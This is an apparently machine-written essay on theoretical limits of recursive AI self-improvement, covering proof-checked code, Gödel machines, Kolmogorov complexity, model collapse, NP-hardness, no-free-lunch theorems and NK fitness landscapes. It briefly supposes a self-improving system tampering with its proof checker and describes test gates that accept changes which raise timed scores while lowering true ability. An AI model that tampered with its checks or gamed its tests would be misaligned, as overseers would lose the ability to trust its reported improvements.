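Rice's theorem is about methods that have to work for every program, but programmers can choose to write programs whose behavior is easy to prove things about. For example, a loop that handles each item in a finite list once must stop. If the programmer also supplies a proof that each step of the code is safe, a checker can verify the proof mechanically without having to find one. When the proof fails, the programmer rewrites the code until the checker accepts a proof.

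A project announced in October 2026 by Anthropic and its partner Theorem did this at scale. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests of 123 open-source libraries into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in these libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs concern the compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. The earlier proof that the seL4 operating system kernel is correct, a landmark in formal verification, took about 20 person-years.

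Claude can be an unreliable prover because Rocq checks its proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates when it writes proofs, because the checker rejects the bad ones and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. A self-improving system could use the same arrangement. Nobody would need to predict the prover's behavior, however complex it became, as long as it couldn't tamper with the checker.

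These guarantees cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs in a model of Linux, and only the properties written in each specification. Proving that a library cannot crash also does not prove that one version is better than another. For low-level code, a proof of improvement could show that the new routine returns the same results as the old one in fewer steps. Such a proof is hard to imagine for a neural network's weights, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "better at research" for a checker to apply.

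*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent learns a yes-or-no rule about whole numbers by questioning a teacher. The agent wants to know when it can dismiss the teacher and still be right about every number. How hard this is depends on how much it knows about the rule's structure. If it knows that the answer is the sum, modulo 2, of some of the number's last three binary digits, then asking about 1, 2 and 4 settles every answer. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 would not, because the answer for 6 follows from the other two. But if the agent receives arbitrary code in place of "the last three digits", no program can always work out how many questions are enough, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

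### Accepting changes by proof or by testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is the classic design for self-improvement by proof. The program contains a formal description of its own code and goals, and a procedure that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the search procedure, but only after it proves that the rewrite will raise its expected score. If its assumptions about the world are true, it never accepts a change for the worse.

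The disadvantage, as Moser and colleagues show, is that any gate of this kind rejects infinitely many genuine improvements. A program can list everything that a proof system can prove, but no program can list all the true improvements, because one program may be better than another only because the other never halts, and there is no general way to confirm that. Finding the proofs is also a practical problem. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, treats Gödel machines as variants of a brute-force search through all possible programs, which would find the best one in theory but is not feasible in practice. The alternative is a system with enough scientific competence to engineer its replacement and test it. Present-day systems work this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's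 Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs.

Testing avoids undecidability if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for at most T steps, because it can then try them all and pick one that scores higher. The self-referential trick no longer works, because the candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate would run out of time and score zero. But the gate guarantees only a higher score within the time limit.

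Moser and colleagues construct a case where this goes wrong without any trickery. A program solves all ten of its tasks, but each just after the time limit, so its test score is zero and its true score is ten. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, which raises the test score to one and lowers the true score to nine. After five such updates, all of which pass the gate, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

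Tests also miss errors that happen only on unusual inputs. One bug that the verification project found, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of a rule that the software should follow, and told the model the rule. Fuzzing, which means trying large numbers of generated inputs, found one of the bugs. Informal correctness proofs, which no machine checked, led the model to all 21. When the model had to infer the rule from the code, fuzzing found none and the informal proofs found eight.

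The comparison slightly understates how well fuzzing works, since widely used software has usually been fuzzed heavily already and the remaining bugs are the ones fuzzing tends to miss. Still, reasoning about code clearly finds some bugs that running it misses. The drop from 21 to eight also suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing what the code is supposed to do.

A self-improving system that relies on tests will therefore accept some bad changes, but it can still improve overall. If nine out of ten accepted changes each make the system 1 percent faster and the tenth makes it 3 percent slower, it ends up about 6 percent faster. Hidden errors that make later tests less reliable are more worrying, because they can affect every round that follows.

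### How much a closed program can gain

A different argument is that a program cannot improve itself much because it started with so little information. This argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, number or piece of software.

Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, used Kolmogorov complexity to bound what a self-improving program can gain. His argument applies to a program that receives no outside input, makes no random choices and rewrites itself once per round. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce version n by running it for n rounds, so a full description of version n needs only the first program, the number n and a few fixed words of instruction. Writing n takes about log n binary digits, so version n can have only about log n more bits of Kolmogorov complexity than the first version,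 plus a constant. This bound is written O(log n). For a million rounds, the log n term is about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text.

Mahoney's theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure knowledge or ability. A program that added one random coin flip to its own code each round would gain a full bit of complexity every time, far more than Mahoney's bound allows a closed program, and it would never get better at anything. Great ability can also require very little complexity. A page of code is enough to play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, although no computer could finish the calculation. The complete table of perfect moves therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, and the difference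 in complexity between a hopeless player and a perfect one is at most a page of code.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows what a short program can gain from computation alone. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network that chose moves more or less at random. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure looks ahead along the suggested lines. AlphaZero plays games against itself and trains the network to predict their results and to imitate the search, which picks better moves than the network would alone. The improved network then makes the search stronger. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

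It used no human games. If we replace its random choices with the output of a fixed random-number generator, we could reproduce the final network from the rules, the training code and the number of training steps. Mahoney's bound then applies almost exactly and allows a gain of a few dozen bits, which was enough to go from random moves to superhuman chess.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement than for the narrower point about information. Its training code stayed the same, so it got better at chess and not at designing learning systems. Chess also has exact rules and a clear winner. A closed loop can also stop producing improvements. Yampolskiy describes applying a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, to its own source code. It might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent the second, and after a few more rounds the gains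 would end because the compiler has a fixed set of optimizations. Mahoney's bound doesn't measure that limitation.

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett defined in the 1980s, is a better measure of what AlphaZero gained. An object's logical depth is roughly the time it takes to compute the object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest description is the string itself and the program only has to copy it out. Bennett's example of something deeper is an almanac of planetary positions. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and a starting position, but its owner doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

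Depth can grow in a closed system, but Bennett proved that it grows slowly: no quick process is likely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so a program needs a long running time to produce depth. Irreducibility makes the result of a long computation worth keeping, because other systems have no shortcut for computing it. Deep results aren't necessarily useful, though. For example, row one trillion of rule 30 may be very deep, but it is hard to think of a use for it.

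### When data is the limit

Sebastian Benthall's version of the information argument is about prediction. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis H and updates it after seeing data D, using the formula

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

The reasoner can rewrite its own code to calculate the right-hand side faster or more accurately. Once it has the exact answer, only new data can improve its predictions. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads seven times in ten throws, and every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next throw is 2/3. A superintelligence with only these ten throws would also say 2/3. Benthall concluded that self-modification alone would not produce a runaway superintelligence, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

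Benthall's argument establishes that there is a limit, but not how high it is. Human reasoning falls far short of the exact Bayesian answer on most questions. Someone who read one scientific paper an hour, 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, would read 80,000 papers, while journals publish millions every year. An AI could go far beyond human ability before it reached the limit, by drawing conclusions that follow from existing data but that nobody has drawn.

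Some problems are limited by computation rather than data. The product of two prime numbers contains all the information needed to identify them, and an ideal reasoner would know them immediately. But if the primes have hundreds of digits, real computers using known methods cannot find them in a reasonable time.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, reports an experiment that separates the effect of data from the effect of computation. Predictors were given the first 16 bits of sequences generated by 48 simple hidden programs and had to predict the next 64. Zenil let some predictors search through longer and longer candidate programs without giving them more bits. With the largest search, the best method predicted 74.8 percent of the bits correctly. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits predicted 54.4 percent correctly, not much better than guessing. The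 search methods had a considerable advantage, because Zenil had given them a list of 11,250 possible programs that included the right ones, but their predictions still improved when they did more computation on the same observations.

Benthall's argument matters more for some subjects than for others. An AI trying to predict an election or the effect of a drug needs facts that it cannot produce by thinking, whereas one trying to improve a training algorithm can produce many of the facts it needs by running the algorithm. Running it takes computing time, so the number of chips available is the main limit on software self-improvement.

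### Models trained on their own output

Zenil's main argument is about a closed loop in which each language model learns to imitate text generated by the previous one. Let α be the share of fresh, real data in each round of training, with the rest generated by the current model. In an idealized case where each new model matches its training data perfectly, the real data reduces the error left from the first model to 1 − α times its previous size in each round. With only 5 percent real data, less than 1 percent of the original error is left after 90 rounds.

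If α is zero, nothing pulls the model back. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a million of the model's outputs, and the next model trains on a million samples. There is about a 37 percent chance that the phrase doesn't appear in the samples. If it doesn't, a model that copies the samples exactly will never produce it again. Rare material disappears first, and the outputs become less and less varied. Researchers call this model collapse.

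Zenil supports this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If each model learns about the world only from the previous model's output, it can't have more information about the world than that model had. This is correct, but the theorem does not apply once the loop includes a measurement, a test, a user's complaint or anything else the current model did not generate.

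The first version of Zenil's paper treated collapse as inevitable once real data runs out, and claimed that today's generative AI cannot produce truly novel knowledge. The revised version describes collapse as only one possible outcome, since a model that imitated itself perfectly would stay the same, and accepts that a neural network can produce something new. Zenil now lists several loops to which the argument doesn't apply: a model that speeds up code and times it on a trusted benchmark, one that submits its proofs to a sound proof checker, one that learns from laboratory experiments, and one that plays a game with fixed rules against itself. Even the first version made an exception where a formal, executable environment contains the truth, which covers much of the work in a software loop.

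A second experiment compares three loops that start with the same eight bits of a hidden sequence and run for 14 rounds:

| What the loop learns from | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden program found |
|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True values at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True values at positions it chooses | 100% | 100% |

All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so a system that checked only its own consistency would not have detected any problem with the first. Supplying true values helped, as expected. The loop that chose which positions to test needed about five rounds on average to find the hidden program, compared with about seven for the loop that tested random positions, so a better reasoner can learn more from the same number of tests.

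Evidence from existing AI systems supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and find that stronger signals are associated with stronger demonstrated improvement. They also cite research by Huang and colleagues in which language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

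Zenil's remaining point is that self-improvement needs independent tests. These are easy to find for faster code but much harder to find for research judgment, where the best available judge is often another language model. Zenil measured 26 models and found that those in the same family departed from a mathematical reference predictor in more similar ways than those from different families. The result is exploratory, but it suggests that a model may share the blind spots of other models in its family and so judge their work poorly.

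### Staying within one computational layer

The most general of the 2026 results is also the least restrictive in practice. Lu groups yes-or-no problems into layers by the resource a system needs to solve them, such as a database or a teacher that answers questions. A resource's layer contains every problem that some program could solve with access to it. Lu proves that a program that uses only that resource can never rewrite itself to solve a problem outside the layer, no matter how many times it rewrites itself or changes its method of improvement.

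A fixed program can solve any problem that a self-improving program can, because it can simulate the self-improvement. At any moment, the self-improving program, its memory, its training procedure and its method of improvement are all finite pieces of text. The fixed program can read that text, carry out each rewrite in turn and run the result. No amount of self-improvement can therefore produce a program that solves the halting problem.

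Lu's definition of a layer puts no limit on time or memory, so the one-page program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible line of play is in the same layer as AlphaZero, even though it would never finish computing its first move. Outside data and teachers count as additional resources, which can but need not enlarge the layer. A fixed set of training data, however large, cannot enlarge it by itself, because one could write the data into the program. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, human scientists would be in the same layer.

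Lu states that the theorem puts no upper limit on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that stores the answer to every question it has worked out. The agent can keep adding answers forever, and so keep widening the range of questions it can answer instantly, but it never leaves the layer in which it started.

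## Hard problems, worst cases and the no-free-lunch theorems

Lu's layers don't account for running time, which is what computer scientists usually have in mind when they call a problem hard. Another version of the complexity argument is that a system improving its own software will keep encountering problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time.

### Coloring a program

A compiler has to decide where a program keeps its intermediate values. The fastest places are the processor's registers, and a typical processor has only 16 or 32 for general use. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. Finding an allocation amounts to coloring a graph that has a dot for each value and a line between any two values the program needs at the same time. With 16 registers, each dot gets one of 16 colors, and no line may join two dots of the same color. If no such coloring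 exists, the compiler has to keep some values in main memory, which is much slower.

With 100 values and 16 registers, there are about 10^120 ways to assign the colors, but checking one takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of dots. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. "Are 16 colors enough?" is in NP because a valid coloring is such a proof. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within such a bound without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

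A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Coloring a graph with three or more colors is NP-hard. So is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Engineers face it when they plan the path of a drill over a circuit board. If P and NP differ, every method for these problems is slow on some inputs. This is worst-case hardness, a lower bound on the effort an algorithm needs on the most difficult inputs of a given size.

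### The argument from NP-hardness

In online forum debates, one commenter used these facts to argue that an intelligence explosion was less likely. Making better computers involves NP-hard problems in circuit design and memory management, so if P and NP are far enough apart, attempts to improve hardware and software could soon meet diminishing returns. The commenter thought this applied mainly to software improvement, because hardware seemed to have much more room for physical improvement. Others replied that both had already improved a great deal despite these problems, and that a system could improve itself by solving the many easier ones.

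The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument with numbers. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort N², then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen quotes Naam and replies that the AI could simply copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 percent as intelligent with little effort. Branwen also lists the assumptions behind the general argument. It assumes that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, and that agents can solve only small instances of them, so the best agent handles only slightly larger instances than its rivals. It also assumes that the extra reward for solving these larger instances is slight and has only small long-term consequences. Branwen thinks each assumption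 is questionable or false, and gives several separate replies.

Worst cases may be rare. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, can take about n² steps on an unlucky list of n items, but programmers often prefer it to methods with better worst-case guarantees because it is usually faster. Satisfiability (SAT), the NP-hard problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that meet a list of conditions, is also often easier than its worst case. Branwen cites a planning program that turned a satellite scheduling problem into a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables and then found a plan in 14.5 seconds. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, says in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, that people solve SAT all the time in practice, especially to verify hardware and software, although nobody knows a good method for the worst case.

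Register allocation is another example. Many compilers first rewrite a program so that each variable receives its value in only one place. The interference graphs of such programs have a special structure that lets a fast algorithm color them with the fewest colors. Choosing which values to move to memory when the registers run out is still hard, but compilers do it well enough.

This reply is strong because its evidence comes from the same problems the objection relies on, but it doesn't show that typical cases are always easy. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and their codes have held up. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances have brought most of the good implications of P = NP while the codes remain unbreakable. So it matters whether the problems in AI research are more like scheduling satellites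 or breaking codes, and we can't tell which from NP-hardness alone.

Near-optimal answers are often enough. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so the possible saving was less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work on a single computer. A delivery company could have used the tour from the day he found it. An AI trying to make code faster likewise needs an improvement, not a proof that no better version exists.

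This reply is strong for routes but weaker for some other problems, such as graph coloring. Theorists have proved that if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee even a roughly optimal coloring of every graph. Compiler writers get good colorings only because the graphs of real programs are easier than the worst case.

Branwen also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one is thousands of times faster. How much the extra speed helps depends on how quickly the difficulty grows. If a task takes n² steps, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle inputs about 32 times larger in the same time. If it takes 2^n steps, the faster machine can handle only about ten more variables, so the reply is weak against exponential problems. But a software loop often needs to solve problems of the same size sooner, and the faster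 machine solves those in a thousandth of the time. Branwen also suggests that a powerful agent could get more computers, but this doesn't help a strict software loop, in which the stock of chips is fixed.

Engineers can also choose an easier problem. In Branwen's example, people paint lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't have to navigate well. Neural networks are an even better example. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of just three neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Developers today can train networks with billions of weights because they don't look for the best possible weights and are free to choose networks that train well. I find it hard to think of a stronger reply, because this NP-hard problem is central to AI development and has not stopped it.

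Small advantages can bring large rewards, especially in competition. Branwen calculated from 2016 ratings that the chess program Komodo would take about 94 percent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This is a good reason not to infer from NP-hardness that AI will never matter much, but it has less to do with whether the self-improvement loop fades. A training program has no opponent, so making it 1 percent faster saves about 1 percent of the time. If such gains keep coming, they compound, and 100 in a row would make the program 2.7 times as fast.

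### Limits that fell in 2026

Most of the limits in this debate were conjectures, and AI refuted several of them in the autumn of 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, searches inward from both ends of the list for two others that cancel it. That takes about n steps for each number, or n² in total. Decades of work brought only minor savings, so many researchers assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network.

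*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and strengthened it.

Researchers had shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about finding triangles in a network, and took this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, so the same translations now speed up both problems and many others.

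The new method calculates selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices without calculating the whole product. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a simpler version with weaker exponents. In this version, each entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product used only for that entry. Each product in the pool is used for many entries, so the pool is small compared with the number of entries. Applying the rule repeatedly to smaller blocks makes the saving grow with the size of the problem.

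The saving from the new 3SUM method grows very slowly with the length of the list. For a billion numbers, n² is about 1.017 times n^1.9992, so the method saves less than 2 percent of the steps if we ignore constant factors. The list would have to contain about 10^376 numbers for the method to halve the number of steps. We can't really ignore the constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Computer scientists call methods that are faster only on absurdly large inputs "galactic algorithms". The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* predicts that an AI would quickly improve a good part of published computer science and then struggle to find more improvements. The 3SUM result shows that even a famous improvement may have no practical use.

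Later in October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, must grow exponentially with the number of variables n, as 2^(cn) does for some fixed c above zero. The models found algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly like n × log log n / √(log n). The commenter in the forum debate had mentioned strong versions of this hypothesis as especially severe limits on self-improvement.

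These algorithms are galactic too. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older methods for general 3-SAT only at around 2^8,600,000,000 variables, and calculates that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can overtake them below about 2^6,000. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, expects almost nobody to see immediate consequences, according to an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

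Theorists have already fallen back on an older conjecture, the satisfiability hypothesis of 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain that it rules out only larger savings, such as an exponent of n^0.99 in place of n. They show that many lower bounds based on the refuted hypothesis survive in slightly weaker form, including the bound for coloring a graph with three colors. The worst cases of the problem behind register allocation therefore still look extremely hard.

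The October results weaken the argument from NP-hardness, because AI found ways past limits that experts had relied on for decades. But they add little to the case for an intelligence explosion, since neither makes the next model noticeably cheaper to train.

A later result is more relevant to the self-improvement loop. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech news report, describes OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying square matrices is exactly 2.25. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in training, so this is the kind of limit that skeptics need. But the ordinary method has an exponent of 3, and for matrices with 10,000 rows the difference is a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants. The practical benefit will depend on how well the new method runs on real chips. The theorem also doesn't prevent developers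 from using less precise arithmetic or designing networks that need fewer multiplications.

### P versus NP

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to P versus NP, still lists the problem as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review. The nearest result is the proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about an algebraic counterpart, VP versus VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of it on November 23.

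NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture with two formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each formula has more than six billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, Gaussian elimination, which takes about n³ steps for an n × n matrix. VP contains the families of formulas that can be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications bounded by a power of n. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not in VP, which would mean it has no comparable shortcut.

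The conjecture is true. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the number of operations must grow at least as fast as the exponential of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both rates eventually exceed every fixed power of n but are far below 2^n, which is about what the best known method needs.

These proofs don't settle P versus NP, because a yes-or-no question can be easier to answer than the corresponding formula is to compute. The VNP version of the traveling salesman problem multiplies the symbols along each tour and adds up the products for all tours, but deciding whether a short enough tour exists doesn't require calculating that sum. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 percent after the VP versus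 VNP proofs.

Whether P equals NP doesn't matter much for self-improvement. Engineers already work as if P and NP differ, so a proof that they do would not take away any method they now use. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Aaronson notes that the limit might well apply to human brains too, and that machines could surpass people just by having better imperfect methods. A proof that P equals NP might not change much either, if the method it provided took n^100 steps.

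### Searching without knowledge

Clever algorithms for 3SUM or register allocation exploit what people know about the problem. Suppose instead that an improver knows only the scores of the designs it has already tested. David Wolpert and William Macready studied this situation in a 1995 Santa Fe Institute working paper and published the main results in 1997 as *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all objective functions, meaning all possible ways of assigning scores to designs. The theorem assumes a finite number of designs and scores, and doesn't count repeat tests of the same design.

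An example with three designs, A, B and C, shows why. Each design scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so there are eight possible objective functions. One method tests the designs in the order A, B, C, and another tests them in the order C, B, A.

| Scores of A, B, C | Tests to find a 1, starting with A | Tests to find a 1, starting with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
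| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods need 11 tests in total for the seven functions with a working design. Choosing the next test based on earlier scores wouldn't help, because whatever scores the searcher has seen, exactly half of the functions that match them give a 1 to any untested design. With more designs and more possible scores, a method that searches near its best result so far still does no better on average than one that searches near its worst.

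The theorem depends on counting all the functions equally. Suppose an engineer knows that C always works if B does, and that B always works if A does. Only four rows of the table are then possible: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. If the engineer starts with C, she finds a working design in one test whenever there is one, while starting with A takes her two tests on average.

Real design problems have structure of this kind, although it is rarely so neat. If a program has 30 on/off settings, there are about a billion designs, and about 2^1,000,000,000 ways to label each one as working or not. Fewer than 2^10,000,000 of these labelings could come from a computer program shorter than ten million bits (a little over a megabyte). Almost all the functions in Wolpert and Macready's average are therefore patternless lists that no program of that size could produce. Whether code runs fast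 enough on a given chip depends on the code and the chip, and programs with similar code often run at similar speeds. A search method that uses this structure can do much better than blind search on the problems engineers actually have. It must do worse on other functions because the average stays the same, but those functions may never come up in practice.

The theorem does rule out a universal improver, a program that searches better than others whatever the problem. An AI can't get around this by learning which search methods worked in the past, because a rule for choosing among methods is also a search method, so the theorem applies to it. Any advantage has to come from knowledge about the problems at hand, which its designers can build in or the AI can learn from data. An AI that gets very good at speeding up code may therefore be no better at planning drug trials, as premise 4 suggests.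 But it might improve at both if the two tasks have enough structure in common, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that they don't.

The no-free-lunch theorem restricts the software loop only mildly, because the loop needs an AI that gets better at a limited range of tasks, such as writing fast code and choosing training methods, and these have plenty of structure to learn. The theorem also doesn't imply that improvements get harder to find as a design gets better. That depends on how the scores of related designs are connected, and the theorem removes any such connection by averaging over all possible ways of scoring the designs.

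## The search for better designs when parts depend on each other

Researchers often picture possible designs as a fitness landscape, which maps each design to its quality. Improving a design means searching for higher points. A searcher can climb by making small changes if similar designs have similar quality, but climbing hardly works if every small change alters quality unpredictably. In the 1980s Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist who spent years at the Santa Fe Institute, built a model that can produce both kinds of landscape and those in between. This line of research bears more directly on diminishing returns than any other work associated with the institute.

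### Kauffman's NK model

A design in the NK model has N parts, each in state 0 or 1, so there are 2^N designs. Each part's contribution to the design's quality depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The modeler draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for each combination of those K + 1 states. The design's quality is the average of the N contributions.

Suppose there are three parts and K is 1. A's contribution also depends on B, B's on C, and C's on A. One possible set of draws gives these qualities:

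| Design (A, B, C) | A's contribution | B's contribution | C's contribution | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 010 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 011 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 101 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

An engineer who changes one part at a time gets stuck at design 000, a local peak, because changing any one of its three parts makes it worse. The best design is 111, but to get there she has to change all three parts at once or accept a worse design along the way. If she always makes the best single change available, she ends up at 000 from half of the eight starting designs.

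If K is 0, each part has a best state whatever the others do, so there is only one peak and climbing always reaches it. If K is N − 1, the maximum, every change redraws every contribution. A design is then a peak if it is the best of N + 1 unrelated random draws, itself and its N neighbors, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 16 parts, there are about 3,900 peaks on average. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes an intermediate landscape with 16 parts, a K of 5 and 296 peaks. The 295 lower peaks are on average 81 percent as good as the best design, compared with 60 percent for all designs, so getting stuck on one is a modest setback.

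The problem gets worse in large designs if K grows along with N. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* works out the case K = N − 1. The average of many random numbers is nearly always close to 0.5, and the local peaks are only slightly higher, by roughly √(ln(N + 1)/(6N)). That puts a typical peak at about 0.59 with 100 parts and 0.53 with 1,000. Each successful change also roughly halves the number of better designs, so a search on a 1,000-part design gets stuck after about ten improvements. Kauffman called this the "complexity catastrophe".

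There is no catastrophe if K stays small while N grows. A little interdependence even helps. In the simulations in *Evolving Nano Particle Cancer Treatments with Multiple Particle Types* (2020), the peaks get higher until K reaches about 8, then start to fall. So the model supports the complexity argument only if adding parts to a system also makes each part depend on more of the others. The parts of real organisms do not seem to be that interdependent. In *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) cite several measurements of real fitness landscapes, all less rugged than the fully random model.

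Even finding a local peak can take very long. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) proves that for any K of at least 2 there are NK landscapes where, from some starting designs, every uphill path has exponentially many steps. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical searches take this long. It is also an awkward argument for skeptics of self-improvement, since a searcher on such a path keeps finding improvements. The same paper describes landscapes with a single peak where a typical uphill walk is enormously long, although a path of fewer than N steps exists from every design. On those landscapes, a searcher would gain far more from choosing better steps than from testing designs faster.

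### New bests from random tries

In a fully random landscape, each new design is a fresh draw, and all that matters is how often a draw beats every earlier one. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the standard argument. After n tries, each of the n is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest one is the best is 1/n. The expected number of new bests, counting the first try, is therefore

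1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

On average, a thousand tries give about 7.5 new bests and a million give about 14.4, so the first thousand tries produce more new bests than the next 999,000. This holds for any distribution of scores if the tries are independent and no two scores tie.

The waits between new bests are also very uneven. If try 1,000 was a new best, the next one has an even chance of coming after try 2,000, because the best of the first 2,000 tries is equally likely to be in either half. Extremely long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite.

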